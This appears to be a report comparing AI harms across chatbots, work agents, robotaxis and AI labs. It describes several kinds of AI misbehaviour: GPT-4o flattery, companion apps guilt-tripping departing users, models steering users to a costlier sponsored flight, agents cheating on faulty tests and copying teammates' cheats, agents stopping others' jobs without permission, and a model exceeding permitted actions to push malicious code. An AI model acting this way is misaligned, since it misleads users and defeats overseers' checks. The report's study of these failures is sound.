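A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

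The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This incident is the best evidence from a real product that training on users' approval contributes to harm, although OpenAI changed several things at once. It doesn't show that advertising was to blame, because ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time. OpenAI wanted users to like its product, as a seller of accounting software would.

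User approval may not be the main source of flattery in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of their training. Most of the flattery came from the early stages, in which the models learned from large amounts of text and from example answers. Later training on people's preferences between answers increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

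*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues had found this behavior to be common in the earliest versions, so the two studies conflict on when it starts. Neither study tested the effect of adding thumbs-up ratings from millions of customers to training, as OpenAI did.

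### Companions and loneliness

The lawsuits against Character.AI concern terrible individual cases. Studies of typical users find smaller and more mixed effects.

In the largest trials, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the inner workings of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less eager to form a relationship (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to talk to one only once. On a 100-point scale, people first rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet people who talked to the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no measurable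 benefit to their psychological or social health.

A company that judged these models by their first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the friendlier ones later.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

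*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. Users also chose to use the app themselves, and some may have done so because their social lives were already getting worse.

The closest link between manipulation and commercial benefit comes from how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps after a simulated user had said farewell. Five of the six used tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out, and these tactics increased engagement. This doesn't show that the companies intended it, and it isn't clear that longer conversations made them money, since each reply costs money to generate.

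Harm can also occur without any effort to hold attention. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) than those who stopped for one day, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI.

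The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and their general emotional state didn't change. If the result holds, work software could make people lonelier simply by being useful, and charging for it by subscription wouldn't prevent that.

### Hidden and open persuasion

A chatbot that millions of people trust could push their opinions in a direction its owner prefers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it. After a four-week introduction, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the topic fit naturally. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation.

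One open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while hidden persuasion moved it by about 1 point, and the true effect of hidden persuasion could be zero. On a broader measure of opinion, hidden persuasion had a small effect, just large enough to be statistically detectable.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, 40% never saw a mention, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

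The comparison also favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect right after the conversation. In a separate test, they asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

Other experiments confirm that open persuasion works. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no good evidence of such effects outside studies.

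These results are less reassuring about advertising than about politics, because few people bring up basic income, but people who want a flight will raise the subject themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of 23 leading models, when mildly instructed to favor a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. A repeat on open models gave similar results, though users could avoid the problem by asking for a table of their options.

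This result ties a harm directly to a way of making money, but only in a test. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, companies were mostly selling clearly labeled advertisements.

### Cheating and neglect in teams of agents

The main dangers of work software, such as cheating by AI agents, have little to do with holding users' attention. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

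Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. A company could reduce the risk by keeping rejected work out of the shared record or by having honest agents post warnings. The warnings worked well if they came before the system accepted a cheat.

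Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Agents can also do harm by sticking to their own part of a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

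With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis patients 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams tested the complete system less often and were less likely to fix dangerous results when they found them. These differences statistically explained 84% of the gap. Putting one agent in charge of safety and writing down the safety requirements reliably helped, while group chats and having agents review each other's work did not.

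The teams could not meet both the safety target and the budget. Meeting the safety target required treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, but the budget allowed only $1,000. The teams that missed more patients also spent less. A hospital with an achievable budget might see a smaller gap.

In a second task, the agents built a system to recommend news. For four of the five models, the team's system recommended more misinformation than the single agent's, by 12 to 17 percentage points. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a company couldn't have predicted the model's sepsis result from this one. The task also shows how problems in one destination can affect another, since a mistake by programming agents could change what millions of people see in a feed.

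Neither study links the failures to a business model. Companies use teams of agents to get work done quickly, but a hospital or charity that used them could have the same problems.

### Accidents with cars and robots

Physical automation has the best accident records. US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars since 2021.

Waymo's driverless cars had driven 56.7 million miles in four US cities by the end of January 2025. Waymo researchers estimated that, over that distance, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries (Kusano et al., 2025). Waymo has an interest in the result, though the estimate relies partly on crash reports that outsiders can check. The distance is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because American drivers have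 about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, or fewer than one per 56.7 million.

The worst known recent failure involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

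Factory robots have a longer history. Layne (2023) counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, or fewer than two a year. Most involved stationary robots. Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's exposure to robots reduced annual workplace injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. The same areas had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, perhaps because some people lost their jobs to robots. Most robots in these records followed fixed programs, so a robot that plans its own movements to pick up a box could have quite different accidents.

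Companies also release physical systems differently from software. Factories usually fence off fast robots or use sensors that stop them when someone comes near, and the company that installs a robot is expected to assess the risks of that workplace. US car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, but California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public. Waymo adds one city at a time, whereas OpenAI released its flattering model to ChatGPT's users in two days.

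Liability is also clearer for robotaxis than for chatbots. If a robotaxi breaks someone's leg, there is a medical bill, a known vehicle and a long history of similar court cases. Courts have only begun to decide when a chatbot counts as a product whose maker is liable for defects. In May 2025, a judge let such a claim against Character.AI proceed, although the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

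These differences may shrink. A company with thousands of cars on the road can update them all at once, and a mistake in the new software would affect every car. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year, including several times after an update meant to fix the problem. The district could see this because its buses had cameras. If robots come to share general-purpose models with chatbots, a single fault could affect both.

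### Failures inside AI labs

When an AI company uses its own models for research, there are no outside customers to complain about problems. Its staff see the records but may have agreed to keep them confidential. Many failures would also look like ordinary bad research. For example, an agent might cheat on a test and make a new training method seem better than it was.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives some idea of what might go wrong when AI agents share computing. It simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers whose agents had to share a limited budget for running AI models overnight. With one agent per researcher, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank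 other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

A real lab would presumably notice if most of its computing budget went to waste. Cheating on safety tests would be more serious, because the lab might release a dangerous model, or use it to train the next one, before anyone found out.

One incident shows that a test can affect people outside the organization running it. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test that summer, a model went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute disclosed this voluntarily, in two sentences of a post published in December.

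AI companies disclose some failures in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. These usually accompany a release, so they may include little about models that a company keeps for itself. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The individual incident reports aren't public, and they cover only incidents that the company notices.

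### The four settings compared

The entries below are rough judgments, and the ones for AI research have the least evidence behind them.

| Setting | People exposed | Severity | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention products | Hundreds of millions within days | Usually mild, occasionally fatal | Companies can withdraw a model quickly, but lost time and relationships may not come back | Obvious flattery is easy to see, gradual harm is not |
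| Work software | Users, plus anyone their work affects | Depends on the task, and could be fatal in a hospital | Easy for code with backups, hard for decisions already made | Low until somebody checks the work |
| Physical automation | Passengers, workers and people nearby | Injury or death | Companies can stop a fleet, but not undo injuries | High |
| AI research inside labs | Few at first, possibly everyone later | Unknown, possibly the highest | Hard if the fault passes into later models | Very low |

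The number of people exposed to a fault affects both how much harm it does and how visible that harm is. Suppose a fault seriously harms one ChatGPT user in 100,000. With 500 million users, that would be 5,000 people, but most of them would never meet another victim, and their doctors might not ask about chatbots. If Waymo's cars seriously injured someone on one ride in 100,000, they would have caused about 15 such injuries in California in September 2026, probably all with police reports. The chatbot would have harmed over 300 times as many people, but anyone would be less likely to connect the cases.

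Severity is harder to compare because it depends on what the system is allowed to do. For harms to individuals, a hospital's work software may be closer in severity to a robotaxi than to an email assistant.

### Does consumer release reveal faults early?

Supporters of releasing AI to the public can point to GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, but users noticed it within about two days of the full release. Hundreds of millions of users try things that no test designer would think of, and they can compare what they find. If OpenAI had used the same model only inside the company, the fault might have lasted much longer.

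However, the people who tried the model before its release had liked it, and ratings like theirs were part of the reason it flattered people. Public release readily exposes faults that annoy users or look absurd in a screenshot, so a slightly less flattering model might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use for months. Users also can't easily tell whether they would be less lonely without a chatbot, and the 98% who get sensible advice from a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained have no reason to complain.

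A company can get much of the benefit of public release without training on approval, for example by treating complaints as warnings and leaving thumbs-up ratings out of training. But the way it earns money affects whether it will fix a fault that people enjoy. Suppose making a chatbot less flattering would cut the time people spend with it by 5%. If users pay $20 a month and few cancel, the company loses little and saves some computing power. If the company instead earns its revenue from ads shown throughout each conversation, it could lose nearly 5% of that revenue. A subscription company still has some reason to keep the flattery, since people who are attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel.

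Even a fault-free record with consumers would be little evidence of how models behave in the other settings. A consumer chatbot is one model answering one person, while the failures that Vaid and Srinivasan found appeared when agents worked together. Finding such failures before customers do would require testing whole teams of agents on the kind of work they will be given.
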